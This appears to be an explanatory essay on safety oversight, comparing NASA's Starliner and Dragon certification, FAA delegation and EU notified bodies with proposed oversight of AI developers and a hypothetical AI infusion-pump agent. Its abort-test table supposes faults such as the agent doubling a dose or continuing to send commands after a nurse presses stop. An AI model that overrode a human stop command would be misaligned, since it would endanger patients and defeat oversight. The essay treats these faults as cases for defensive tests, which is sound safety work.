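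### An abort test for the infusion agent

Stopping the pump cannot be the infusion agent's safe state, because the drug wears off quickly. Holding the pump at its current rate may also be wrong. If the agent has raised the flow from 10 to 20 millilitres an hour because it misread a note, holding that rate would continue the overdose.

In a better safe state, the pump would cut off the agent, return to the last flow rate at which the arm cuff and the arterial sensor agreed, and call the nurse. The fixed-formula controller would then use the cuff to adjust the rate, within the doctor's limits, until the nurse arrived. If this happened before the patient was in danger, it would be like an ordinary early return and could count towards failure tolerance. A rescue after the patient's blood pressure had already collapsed could not count.

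The agent would need the same three kinds of abort trigger as a rocket. A monitor in the pump would start the abort automatically. The nurse would have a stop button at each bed, and another button at the central screen would stop all four agents.

Suppose again that harm begins ten minutes after the dose goes wrong. With a cuff reading every five minutes, a second reading a minute later to confirm the first, and three minutes for the corrected dose to take effect, the total is nine minutes, which is too close to ten. Reading the cuff every three minutes would reduce the total to seven, though squeezing an arm that often for three days can injure it. If a nurse had to approve the abort and took ten minutes to arrive, neither schedule would work.

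Testers would use the real pump, cuff and alarms with a simulated patient, and inject faults without warning the nurse. They would disable the ordinary backup for each fault, such as the switch that blocks dose reductions after the bed moves, because an abort has to work when the backups have failed. The limits below are invented, and doctors would have to set the real ones.

| Injected fault | Abort must start within | Drug rate after the stop |
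|---|---|---|
| Testers raise the bed 20 centimetres without moving the sensor | 4 minutes | Last rate at which the cuff and sensor agreed |
| The agent doubles the dose after misreading a note | 10 seconds | Rate before the increase |
| The agent loses its network connection while withdrawing the drug | 1 minute | Current rate, with no further reduction until the cuff confirms the pressure |
| The agent keeps sending commands after the nurse presses stop | 1 second | Last agreed rate, or any rate the nurse sets |
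| A faulty update affects all four agents at once | 10 seconds at every bed | Each patient's own last agreed rate |

The agent would pass only if it met all of these criteria:

- The abort starts within the limit in every test, and in the tests of automatic aborts, the monitor has to detect the fault itself.
- The patient's real average pressure is back to at least 65 within five minutes of the abort, without rising to a dangerous level.
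- The patient stays stable for 20 minutes with nobody touching the pump, since the last of four patients might wait 16 minutes for the nurse.
- The agent cannot control the pump again until the nurse deliberately reconnects it.
- Each bed has no more than two false aborts in a month of normal running.

The fourth criterion would prevent the kind of mistake the Cruise car made when it moved again after stopping. The fifth matters because every false abort takes the nurse away from somebody else. A cuff that takes a reading every three minutes takes 480 a day. If 1 reading in 100 wrongly disagreed with the sensor, and a single disagreement triggered an abort, four beds would have about 19 false aborts a day. Requiring a second reading to confirm the disagreement would cut this to about one every five days, if the errors were independent. A badly fitted cuff would probably be wrong both times,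 so the testers should include one.

Five faults in each of the four phases of the agent's mission make 20 combinations, and 59 successful tests of each would total 1,180. At half an hour per test, one rig running day and night could finish in about 25 days. As with the earlier tests of the raised bed, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for each combination is below 5%, but only if testers varied the patients, the notes and the timing. They should also start some tests when the patient is already getting worse for other reasons.

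A design that passed could still fail at a particular bed, just as Boeing's parachute failed because of one hidden pin. Someone might leave the cuff unplugged, or connect the pump to the cuff of the patient in the next bed. So before each run, the nurse should press the stop button and check that the pump cuts off the agent. The pump should also compare the pulse from the cuff with the pulse from the artery. Two patients can have the same pulse rate, so the nurse would still have to follow the tube from the pump to the patient's arm.

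## How authority is divided between the company and NASA

In NASA's commercial crew program, the company produces the evidence of safety, and NASA checks it and decides whether NASA astronauts may fly. If the infusion agent's maker ran all 1,180 abort tests itself and announced that every one had succeeded, the announcement's credibility would depend on who chose the tests, who saw the raw results and who could have rejected them.

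NASA distinguishes between *insight*, its knowledge of what the company is doing, and *oversight*, its power to approve or reject that work. An agency needs both, because it can't reject a bad design it doesn't know about.

### From hazard report to signature

| Step | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review, phase one | The company reports each hazard and proposes controls | Program engineers | Approval comes in phase two |
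| Safety review, phase two | The company revises its reports | Program engineers, who also settle how to verify each control | A NASA control board |
| Safety review, phase three | The company inspects and tests the controls | Program engineers | A NASA control board |
| Closure notices | The company submits data for each requirement | Program staff | The program, and also safety officials for some requirements |
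| Flight tests | The company flies once without a crew and once with one | NASA and the company, in readiness reviews | NASA, which decides whether its astronauts go |
| Agency certification review | The program recommends certification | The technical authorities | The head of the responsible directorate, who chairs the review |
| Certificate | The review passes on its decision | The Administrator | The Administrator |

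Boeing expected to write 119 hazard reports for Starliner and SpaceX 90 for Dragon, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016). GAO illustrates the three phases of a report with a part that has to stay dry. In phase one, the company reports that water could get in and proposes waterproofing. In phase two, NASA approves this control and settles how to verify it, for instance by an inspection and a test. In phase three, the company does the inspection and test and resubmits the report with the results.

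A company whose design can't meet a requirement may ask for a variance, which relaxes the requirement temporarily or permanently. The company must show that the failure in question is unlikely or would do little harm. The control board decides, but any NASA office that reviewed the request and disagrees can appeal, up to the Administrator if necessary.

A closure notice is the company's claim, backed by data, that it has met one requirement. Boeing had 275 notices to close and SpaceX had 278. For each company, 89 of the notices also needed a safety official's approval, including those covering the ability to abort a launch and to leave the capsule in an emergency.

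NASA generally requires certification before the first crewed flight, but under the commercial contracts a crewed test flight supplies part of the evidence for certification. The astronauts who tested Dragon in May 2020 and Starliner in June 2024 therefore flew in uncertified capsules.

NASA gets its insight partly by having some of its staff work at the companies' sites. The companies must also give NASA access to their risk records and tell it about important meetings and tests. NASA does some analysis of its own, such as reviewing software test plans. It can't repeat all of the companies' work, so it looks hardest at what seems most dangerous and samples the rest.

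More evidence also costs money. Under a fixed-price contract, the company does a specified amount of work for an agreed sum, so NASA may have to pay for anything it adds. By April 2018, NASA had paid about $27 million for extra parachute testing at Boeing and $34 million at SpaceX. Changes to its requirements had added another $191 million to Boeing's contract and $91 million to SpaceX's. A NASA engineer who wants another test may therefore have to persuade a manager to pay for it.

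### The backlog

NASA aimed to finish reviewing each hazard report within eight weeks. The companies told NASA OIG that reviews could take six months, and NASA was not tracking review times. By June 2016 the companies had submitted 172 reports and NASA had tentatively approved 105, nearly all on condition that later tests went well.

The closure notices were further behind. GAO found that by March 2018 NASA had approved 30 of Boeing's 275 notices and 7 of SpaceX's 278. Two of the 178 notices that needed a safety official's approval had it. NASA's analysis put the average certification dates at December 2019 for Boeing and January 2020 for SpaceX. To meet those dates, NASA would have had to approve about 24 notices a month, having approved 37 in total by March 2018.

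These figures show how much checking had to happen at the end, which worried both NASA's safety advisory panel and the program's own safety office. NASA wasn't necessarily slow, because a company can't send a notice until it has finished the relevant tests.

Reviewing a request late also makes it harder for NASA to refuse. In October 2014, Boeing asked for a variance on how much electricity Starliner would draw while docked. NASA reasonably wanted measurements from a more mature design before deciding, but Boeing had to keep building and testing in the meantime. If NASA then refused, Boeing would have to redesign hardware it had already tested. NASA OIG warned that many late reports could get less attention than they deserved, or create pressure to grant variances to avoid design changes.

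### Technical authorities

A NASA program manager has a budget and a launch date to meet, and a refused hazard report threatens both, so NASA keeps its technical authorities outside the program's chain of command. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the Administrator must formally delegate authority to each of them, directly or through others, and the program must not fund them. If a technical authority and a manager disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command one level at a time, reaching the Administrator if nobody settles it sooner.

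The separate funding removes one way for a program manager to pressure safety engineers indirectly. If a program paid for its own safety engineers, a manager who was over budget could cut their number or replace the ones who objected most, without ordering anyone to approve anything.

NASA adopted this structure after the Columbia accident. Investigators had found that people who disagreed had trouble getting their views to senior managers, and that some officials held two posts with conflicting duties. They also thought safety staff who worked inside the program might be too familiar with it to judge it well.

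Fifteen years after the accident, GAO found that one official in the commercial crew program held two such posts. As the program's safety manager, the official set priorities and assigned staff within the program's budget and schedule. The official was also the safety technical authority, supposed to judge that work independently, and would have to endorse each certification in both roles. GAO had found a similar arrangement the year before in the organisation that manages NASA's Moon rocket and Orion capsule.

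NASA officials defended the arrangement by saying that the program didn't write the official's performance reviews and that the official could take any conflict to superiors outside the program. Having one person do both jobs also saved money and kept knowledge of the vehicles in one place. These advantages are real, but the conflict remains, because someone who has assigned too few engineers to a hazard would find it hard to complain later that the hazard got too little attention.

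NASA's chief of safety expressed great confidence in the official but acknowledged that holding both posts created an inherent conflict. NASA accepted GAO's recommendation to separate the posts and expected to do so by the end of August 2018.

### Starliner's crewed test

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. When its thrusters failed near the station, the capsule could no longer move forward, but the crew and controllers kept trying to dock. Investigators later endorsed that decision. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, backing away to try again or heading straight home might have made the thruster problems worse.

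SpaceQ (2026) reports that seven of the eight helium manifolds in the capsule's service module also leaked during the mission. Engineers at NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could come home in Starliner.

Those meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the question was settled at one. One participant called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some thought NASA's engineers were having to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had complained of the same reversal.

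NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024. A thruster failed during the descent, leaving only one that could do the same job, and the investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025, nine months after they launched.

### What the investigators found

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, and finished that November. NASA published the findings on 19 February 2026, with 61 formal recommendations by Michigan Public's (2026) count. Ariosto reports that engineers still hadn't established the root cause of the thruster failures by then.

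The team did identify three organisational causes:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the program, so it learned too little about the capsule.
- Boeing had not done enough to make sure that the parts worked together, and the thrusters ended up operating outside the conditions in which they had qualified.
- NASA's program wanted two successful companies, and accepted more risk in order to have them.

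The schedule added to the pressure. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed test, a planned launch was no more than six months away. Few managers would start a long investigation of the thrusters when a launch seemed so close.

Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, called the failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware problems. He promised "leadership accountability" but did not say who would lose a job.

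Boeing didn't dispute the findings in its public statement, which SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) prints in full. It thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems, changed its team's culture in line with the report, and remained committed to NASA's aim of having two companies. By 2025, the problems had cost Boeing more than $2 billion.

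### The mishap label

NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. This covers damage of at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed vehicle and, in most cases, an unexpected departure from controlled flight. It includes the Challenger and Columbia disasters, but also a research plane's recent wheels-up landing in Houston, which hurt nobody. Isaacman put the cost of Starliner's problems at about a hundred times the $2 million threshold.

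The label requires an independent investigation and puts the event in NASA's mishap records, where other programs can learn from it. It also clarifies who is in charge. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety advisory panel, said that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have "dramatically improved" the handling of the crew's return.

NASA took 21 months to apply it. In June 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General blamed ambiguous reporting rules for the delay and said the delay was still affecting the program. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the delay, because the cost was around $200 million, far above the $2 million threshold.

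The same audit found that NASA accepted unrealistic schedules because it was overconfident in Boeing, given the company's long experience and its use of parts that had already flown. NASA also had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training but didn't use it, so it never fully analysed failures there. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists six recommendations, all of which NASA accepted, including making simulator tests of hardware and software changes available to NASA and withholding payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified. The auditors had questioned $127.9 million in payments linked to flights that may never happen.

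### The plan for 2028

Isaacman has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. Emily B reports that the next flight, which will be uncrewed, should launch in January 2027. It will carry cargo and test Boeing's changes to keep the thrusters cooler. NASA hopes to fly astronauts again in 2028.

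Some repairs will come after the uncrewed flight, when Boeing and NASA will finish redesigning the thruster valves and Boeing will fit new thrusters and batteries in the crew module, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). Unless NASA adds another uncrewed test, the first flight with all these parts will have people on board. Ground tests can check much of what changed, but thrusters also failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, after ground tests that had not reproduced the conditions in orbit well enough.

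NASA also plans to buy a fifth and a sixth Starliner flight. The station is due to close in 2030, so a capsule that returns in 2028 will have little time to serve it, although Isaacman expects demand for crewed flights to continue afterwards. He still wants two companies to fly crews, which is sensible in case one has to stop, but the investigators found that NASA had taken too much risk partly because it wanted two companies.

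### Did NASA know too little?

Isaacman's main explanation is that NASA's "limited-touch" management left it without the knowledge to certify Starliner with confidence. The best evidence is a flaw in the system that slows the capsule to leave orbit. NASA required that system to survive two failures. SpaceQ reports that the design had fallen short since early development, but nobody identified this until shortly before the crewed flight. Reviewers who knew the design well should have found the flaw years earlier.

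The thruster problem is harder to explain this way. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might face temperatures beyond those they were qualified for, and some then failed on both uncrewed flights. Earlier investigations often stopped before finding the cause. NASA knew about the failures and accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. NASA's power to refuse was never in doubt, and in the case of the simulator data, it could have had more insight but didn't ask for it.

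Crew Dragon is further evidence that the contract model alone can't account for what went wrong with Starliner. NASA bought Crew Dragon through the same program, with the same kind of fixed-price contract, and certified it in 2020. It has carried crews safely since then.

NASA's approvals didn't predict which capsule would do better. In the spring of 2018, NASA had approved 97% of Boeing's phase-two hazard reports and 11% of its closure notices, compared with 72% and 3% for SpaceX.

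The companies differed in ways the contract did not control. SpaceX had already flown eight cargo missions to the station by August 2016, so NASA had seen an earlier Dragon fly. Boeing did not supervise its subcontractors closely enough. NASA may also have examined SpaceX more closely because it was a newcomer. That would fit the Inspector General's finding about overconfidence in Boeing, but nobody seems to have measured whether the scrutiny differed.

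However, Dragon's success doesn't show that NASA had enough insight into it. A company that engineers well will build a good capsule even if the agency barely understands it. Insight matters most when the company has made a mistake that it hasn't noticed or doesn't want to admit. Dragon's abort system had such a mistake, and no reviewer found it before an explosion on a test stand revealed it in 2019.

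The more convincing account is that limited insight let some of Starliner's flaws go unnoticed, while NASA accepted others it had seen because it wanted a second company. NASA quotes Isaacman as conceding the second point. More access to data would help NASA notice flaws, but it also needs people who can refuse to accept known flaws without worrying about what happens to the program. Technical authorities exist for this purpose. NASA had them in 2024, but the investigators still found that people who disagreed felt discouraged from saying so.

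### Delegation at the FAA

The FAA relied on Boeing more heavily than NASA did. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to employees on Boeing's payroll. By contrast, a NASA technical authority isn't even funded by the NASA program it reviews. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, much more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't know. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires companies applying to certify airliners to disclose safety-critical information, a duty set out in the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*. The law also gives the FAA control over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf and restricts what the agency may delegate. It didn't end delegation, and the FAA would need far more engineers to do all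 the work itself. An advisory committee was still working in July 2026 on another part of the law, which concerns new versions of old designs such as the MAX, according to the FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026).

### Letting the company choose its methods

Under NASA's current rules, a company's spacecraft has to meet specific requirements, such as surviving one failure. *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework* (Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood, 2022) proposes that NASA set the level of safety and let the company decide how to reach it. The company would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The paper calls this an assurance case because it also covers whether the mission will succeed.

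The process would repeat in each phase of a project, from the first concept to disposal:

1. The company proposes criteria for the review at the end of the phase and argues that meeting them would show enough progress towards the safety objectives. NASA has to accept both the criteria and the argument before the work starts.
2. The company plans the work and specifies what evidence it will produce.
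3. It does the work and submits its case.
4. Independent reviewers examine the case, and NASA decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

NASA could set the minimum level of safety as a number, or it could require a vehicle to be at least as safe as earlier ones on the same kind of mission. With the second kind of minimum, the company could argue that its vehicle was safer than the earlier ones without calculating the risk of any of them. The company would also have to make the system as safe as reasonably practicable, so it couldn't leave out an inexpensive improvement just because the system already met the minimum.

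Everett and colleagues would keep fixed rules to a minimum but suggest that an abort system might remain compulsory. The technical standard NASA approved in 2023 still requires failure tolerance, so their framework has not replaced the older approach for crewed vehicles.

A safety case might have exposed Starliner's thruster problem earlier. Everett and colleagues suggest including a claim that states the conditions under which the company understands the system's behaviour, including environmental limits. Boeing would have had to state a temperature range for the thrusters, and the tests from before 2019 would have contradicted it. It would also have been clear that Boeing had the burden of proof, because a company that can't complete its argument has no safety case.

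The company writes the argument that its spacecraft is safe, and it wants that argument to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. NASA made a similar mistake when it trusted Boeing's experience.

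The framework would also give reviewers more work. Checking whether a capsule can survive one failure is a fairly well-defined task, but to judge a company's own argument for a new design, reviewers need to know that design almost as well as the company does. If NASA gives companies more freedom to choose their methods, it will need more insight into their work, and its Inspector General already expects staff shortages to hinder its oversight.

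### Dividing the work for the infusion agent

For the infusion agent, the maker would write a hazard report on the raised bed and propose the arm cuff and the bed switch as controls. The regulator would approve those controls and the test method before testing began. The maker would then run the tests and submit the results in a closure notice. The regulator could reject the notice if, for example, the same nurse had taken part in all 59 tests and knew by the end what to expect.

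The regulator should receive the records of every run, including failures and runs that the maker stopped early. The rules should also oblige the regulator to examine a sample that the maker hasn't chosen, because Boeing's simulator data showed that a right to see the records is not enough. These reviews would have to be quick. If they took six months, as some of NASA's did, the language model might be out of date before they were finished.

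In the hospital, the person who can stop the agent's use on safety grounds should not depend on the intensive care unit for salary or budget. That person also should not manage the project to introduce the agent, even if they know it best.

The hospital and the maker would also need to agree in advance on what counts as a serious event. Suppose the agent halves a patient's dose because of a false reading, and a nurse who happens to walk past corrects it in time. The patient is unharmed, so the staff might record it as a minor problem or not at all. The rules should treat it as seriously as a death, because only luck prevented one, and someone outside the unit should classify it within days. If classification took 21 months, a four-bed unit would treat about 850 more patients while the agent still had the same fault.

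## Who could hold that authority over AI

The review process sketched for the infusion agent needs somebody outside the company who can see its records and reject its evidence. NASA can do both with a capsule, even though it has no legal power over private spacecraft. Boeing could fly tourists on Starliner with an FAA licence and no certificate from NASA.

NASA's power rests on four things. It buys the flights, so a company that fails certification loses its main customer. It employs engineers who can follow the company's work. Its contracts entitle it to see evidence. And the astronauts are its own employees, so NASA has to answer for their deaths. But being a customer can also make NASA more lenient. It accepted more risk on Starliner partly because it wanted a second company to buy from.

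### How the candidates compare with NASA

| Candidate | Buys the service? | Own experts? | Access to evidence | Answers for the people at risk? | Can block use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, for its crews | Yes | Yes | By contract | Yes | Yes, for its own astronauts |
| Hospital | Yes | Few in AI | Whatever it can negotiate | Yes | Yes, in its own wards |
| FDA | No | Yes | By law, for the device | To the public in general | Yes, across the United States |
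| EU notified body | No, the maker pays it | Yes | By law and contract | Only indirectly | Yes, across the EU |
| Government AI institute | No | Yes, in AI models | Mostly by agreement | No | Usually not |
| Auditor the developer hires | No, the developer pays it | Varies | Whatever the developer allows | No | No |

A hospital looks most like NASA because it buys the agent, its own patients are in danger, and it can decline to switch the agent on. But NASA was the main customer for both capsules, while a hospital is one of many customers for the agent's maker. The maker is probably a minor customer of the company that develops the language model. A single hospital would therefore have little leverage if it demanded every test record.

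A large health system would have more leverage over an AI developer than a single hospital would. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs about 170 medical centres and could make access to the developer's safety evidence a condition of buying. In England, National Health Service standards already require the maker of a health IT system to write a clinical safety case, and the hospital to write another covering how it will use the system. But a hospital may want an AI agent because it is short of nurses, which gives it a reason to overlook problems.

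The FDA doesn't buy the products it regulates, but the law gives it the powers that NASA gets from contracts. It can demand more data, inspect a factory, refuse authorisation and order a recall. It also depends less than NASA does on any particular product. Its incentives may make it too strict, because people will blame it for a device that kills patients but rarely for patients who die while a better device waits for approval.

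The FDA's main weakness here is that its authority covers the device, which the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't make. A supplier that wants to keep secrets from the device maker can put them in a *master file*, which only the FDA's reviewers read. This would suit a model developer, but filing is voluntary, so the maker of the infusion agent would have to choose a developer willing to file.

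The UK's AI Security Institute probably knows more about language models than any medical regulator, but it tests them by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers that don't comply. But it focuses on the model and does not assess whether a nurse can take over a pump from the AI in time.

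### Who assesses high-risk AI in Europe

A *notified body* is an organisation, usually a private company, that a European government has approved to check products before they go on sale. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. Under the EU's AI Act, many providers of high-risk systems will never need one.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product | 2 August 2028 |
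| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise generally a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, ranking emergency calls, and safety components of the electricity supply | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |

A provider assesses itself by checking its quality system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signing a declaration that the system complies, and marking the product as compliant. Authorities can investigate later, but nobody outside the company has to review the system first. A provider can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, as long as the provider documents its reasoning. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who object that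 providers largely certify themselves and that industry lobbying made the exemptions too broad.

The Act doesn't assign outside certification according to the danger to life. Software that decides which emergency call gets the first ambulance is clearly in human-critical use, but its provider may assess it alone. In the Act's preamble, the legislators explain that outside certifiers had more experience with product safety than with these uses, so limiting their role was appropriate, at least for an initial phase. Their concern about the certifiers' competence was reasonable, but it isn't evidence that providers will assess their own systems well.

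The duties for listed uses were due in August 2026 and those for products a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were also behind schedule.

The infusion agent's maker would need a notified body to examine the agent's design, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. The EU's medical device rules require this examination for devices in the highest risk class, which includes closed-loop systems, meaning those that measure a patient and adjust the treatment themselves.

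A notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, which is oversight in NASA's sense, but its insight can still fail. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until French government inspectors exposed it in 2010. The company knew when TÜV's inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The EU has since required unannounced inspections of device makers at least once every five years. A maker must also tell a notified body if another one has already refused the same device, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

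### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary arrangement for the most advanced models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

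The accord itself set no dates. After a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

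Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would check. Companies will also set those standards themselves. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) describes this as a wider trend, with providers rather than regulators increasingly setting the standards for their own AI systems. NASA lets companies propose how to verify a control, but it has to approve the method before the test.

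An auditor's only power under the accord is to report its findings to the company's board. It can't delay a release or compel a company to hand over a document. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also suggested a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of those steps.

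The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report that customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like it, but the history of financial auditing supports the objection. After the energy company Enron collapsed, having paid its auditor large consulting fees, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The accord has no equivalent of either measure.

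Even a rigorous audit under the accord might have little to do with patients. The controls focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, so an auditor could check them all without considering whether a model misreads nursing notes. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A system can meet that standard and still be dangerous, as Boeing's MCAS software did when it largely worked as designed but contributed to two fatal crashes.

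A hospital might still take a favourable audit of the model as evidence that the infusion agent is safe, and the developer might cite that audit in court after a death. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

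METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had more insight into an AI developer than most outsiders. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

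Outside access therefore produced something the company's own report had not. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work. That is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight, and the redactions make that question harder to answer.

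Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but METR could not have required it because it had no certificate to withhold. Anthropic decided both whether it had crossed the threshold and what would follow.

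Oversight can work even when the evidence stays secret. NASA reads its contractors' confidential data and the FDA reads trade secrets, and neither has to publish this information before refusing a certificate. A regulator with METR's access could act on evidence redacted from public reports, and an inspector general or a court could later check whether it had acted reasonably. METR can only publish its findings, so every redaction reduces what its work can achieve.

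### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The accord relies heavily on each company's internal safety team. A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of how independent such a team can be. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication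 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still disclose something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Either way, the arrangement is a problem because OpenAI wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. Other safety researchers who deal with outside evaluators now have to guess how much they can say without losing their jobs.

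NASA keeps its technical authorities independent by funding them separately from the programs they review. A company can keep its safety staff out of a product team's budget, but all the money still comes from the same company, so independence has to come mainly from rules about dismissal and disclosure. Before an evaluation starts, the company and its evaluator could agree in writing what staff may share and through which channel. An independent board committee, rather than the executives, could hire and dismiss the head of the safety team. Someone outside the company could review the dismissal of any other team member before it became final. The company could cut off that person's access to secrets immediately but would have to keep paying them until the review was over.

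Aviation has a partial precedent. A law Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes makes it illegal for managers at airliner manufacturers to interfere with employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Under these rules, OpenAI could still dismiss someone who had leaked secrets, but it would have to convince someone outside the company that they had.

### Judging a developer's safety case

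AI companies increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, the structured argument that some NASA experts have proposed for spacecraft. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to be able to make "very confident safety cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their policies. Whoever holds authority over AI will therefore probably spend much of their time judging safety cases.

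*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Suppose the infusion agent's maker claims that misread notes will harm fewer than 1 patient in 667, and reports as evidence that the agent read 3,000 nursing notes without a dangerous mistake. A reviewer would check that the test happened as described, and then whether the claim follows from the result.

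The 3,000 successes don't support the maker's claim by themselves. If the notes are independent, they show with 95% confidence that the agent dangerously misreads fewer than 1 note in 1,000. But if a patient's chart gains 60 notes in three days, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce at least one dangerous misreading in about 6% of runs. To support the claim from notes alone, the maker would need about 120,000 without a mistake. The maker could instead argue that the limit on dose changes and the arm cuff would catch nearly all the mistakes, but the reviewer would then need evidence about those backups too. The reviewer would also ask whether the notes came from hospitals like the one that will use the agent.

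Feakins and colleagues find that developers' safety cases often lack this middle step. One published template goes straight from the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. They also criticise the focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests. In their view, an AI safety case should likewise begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system.

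This is good advice, but a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine. Engineers can usually explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but nobody can reliably predict how a change in training will affect a rare error. The record would still help a reviewer, for example by showing that the developer had noticed confusing abbreviations during training and what it did about them.

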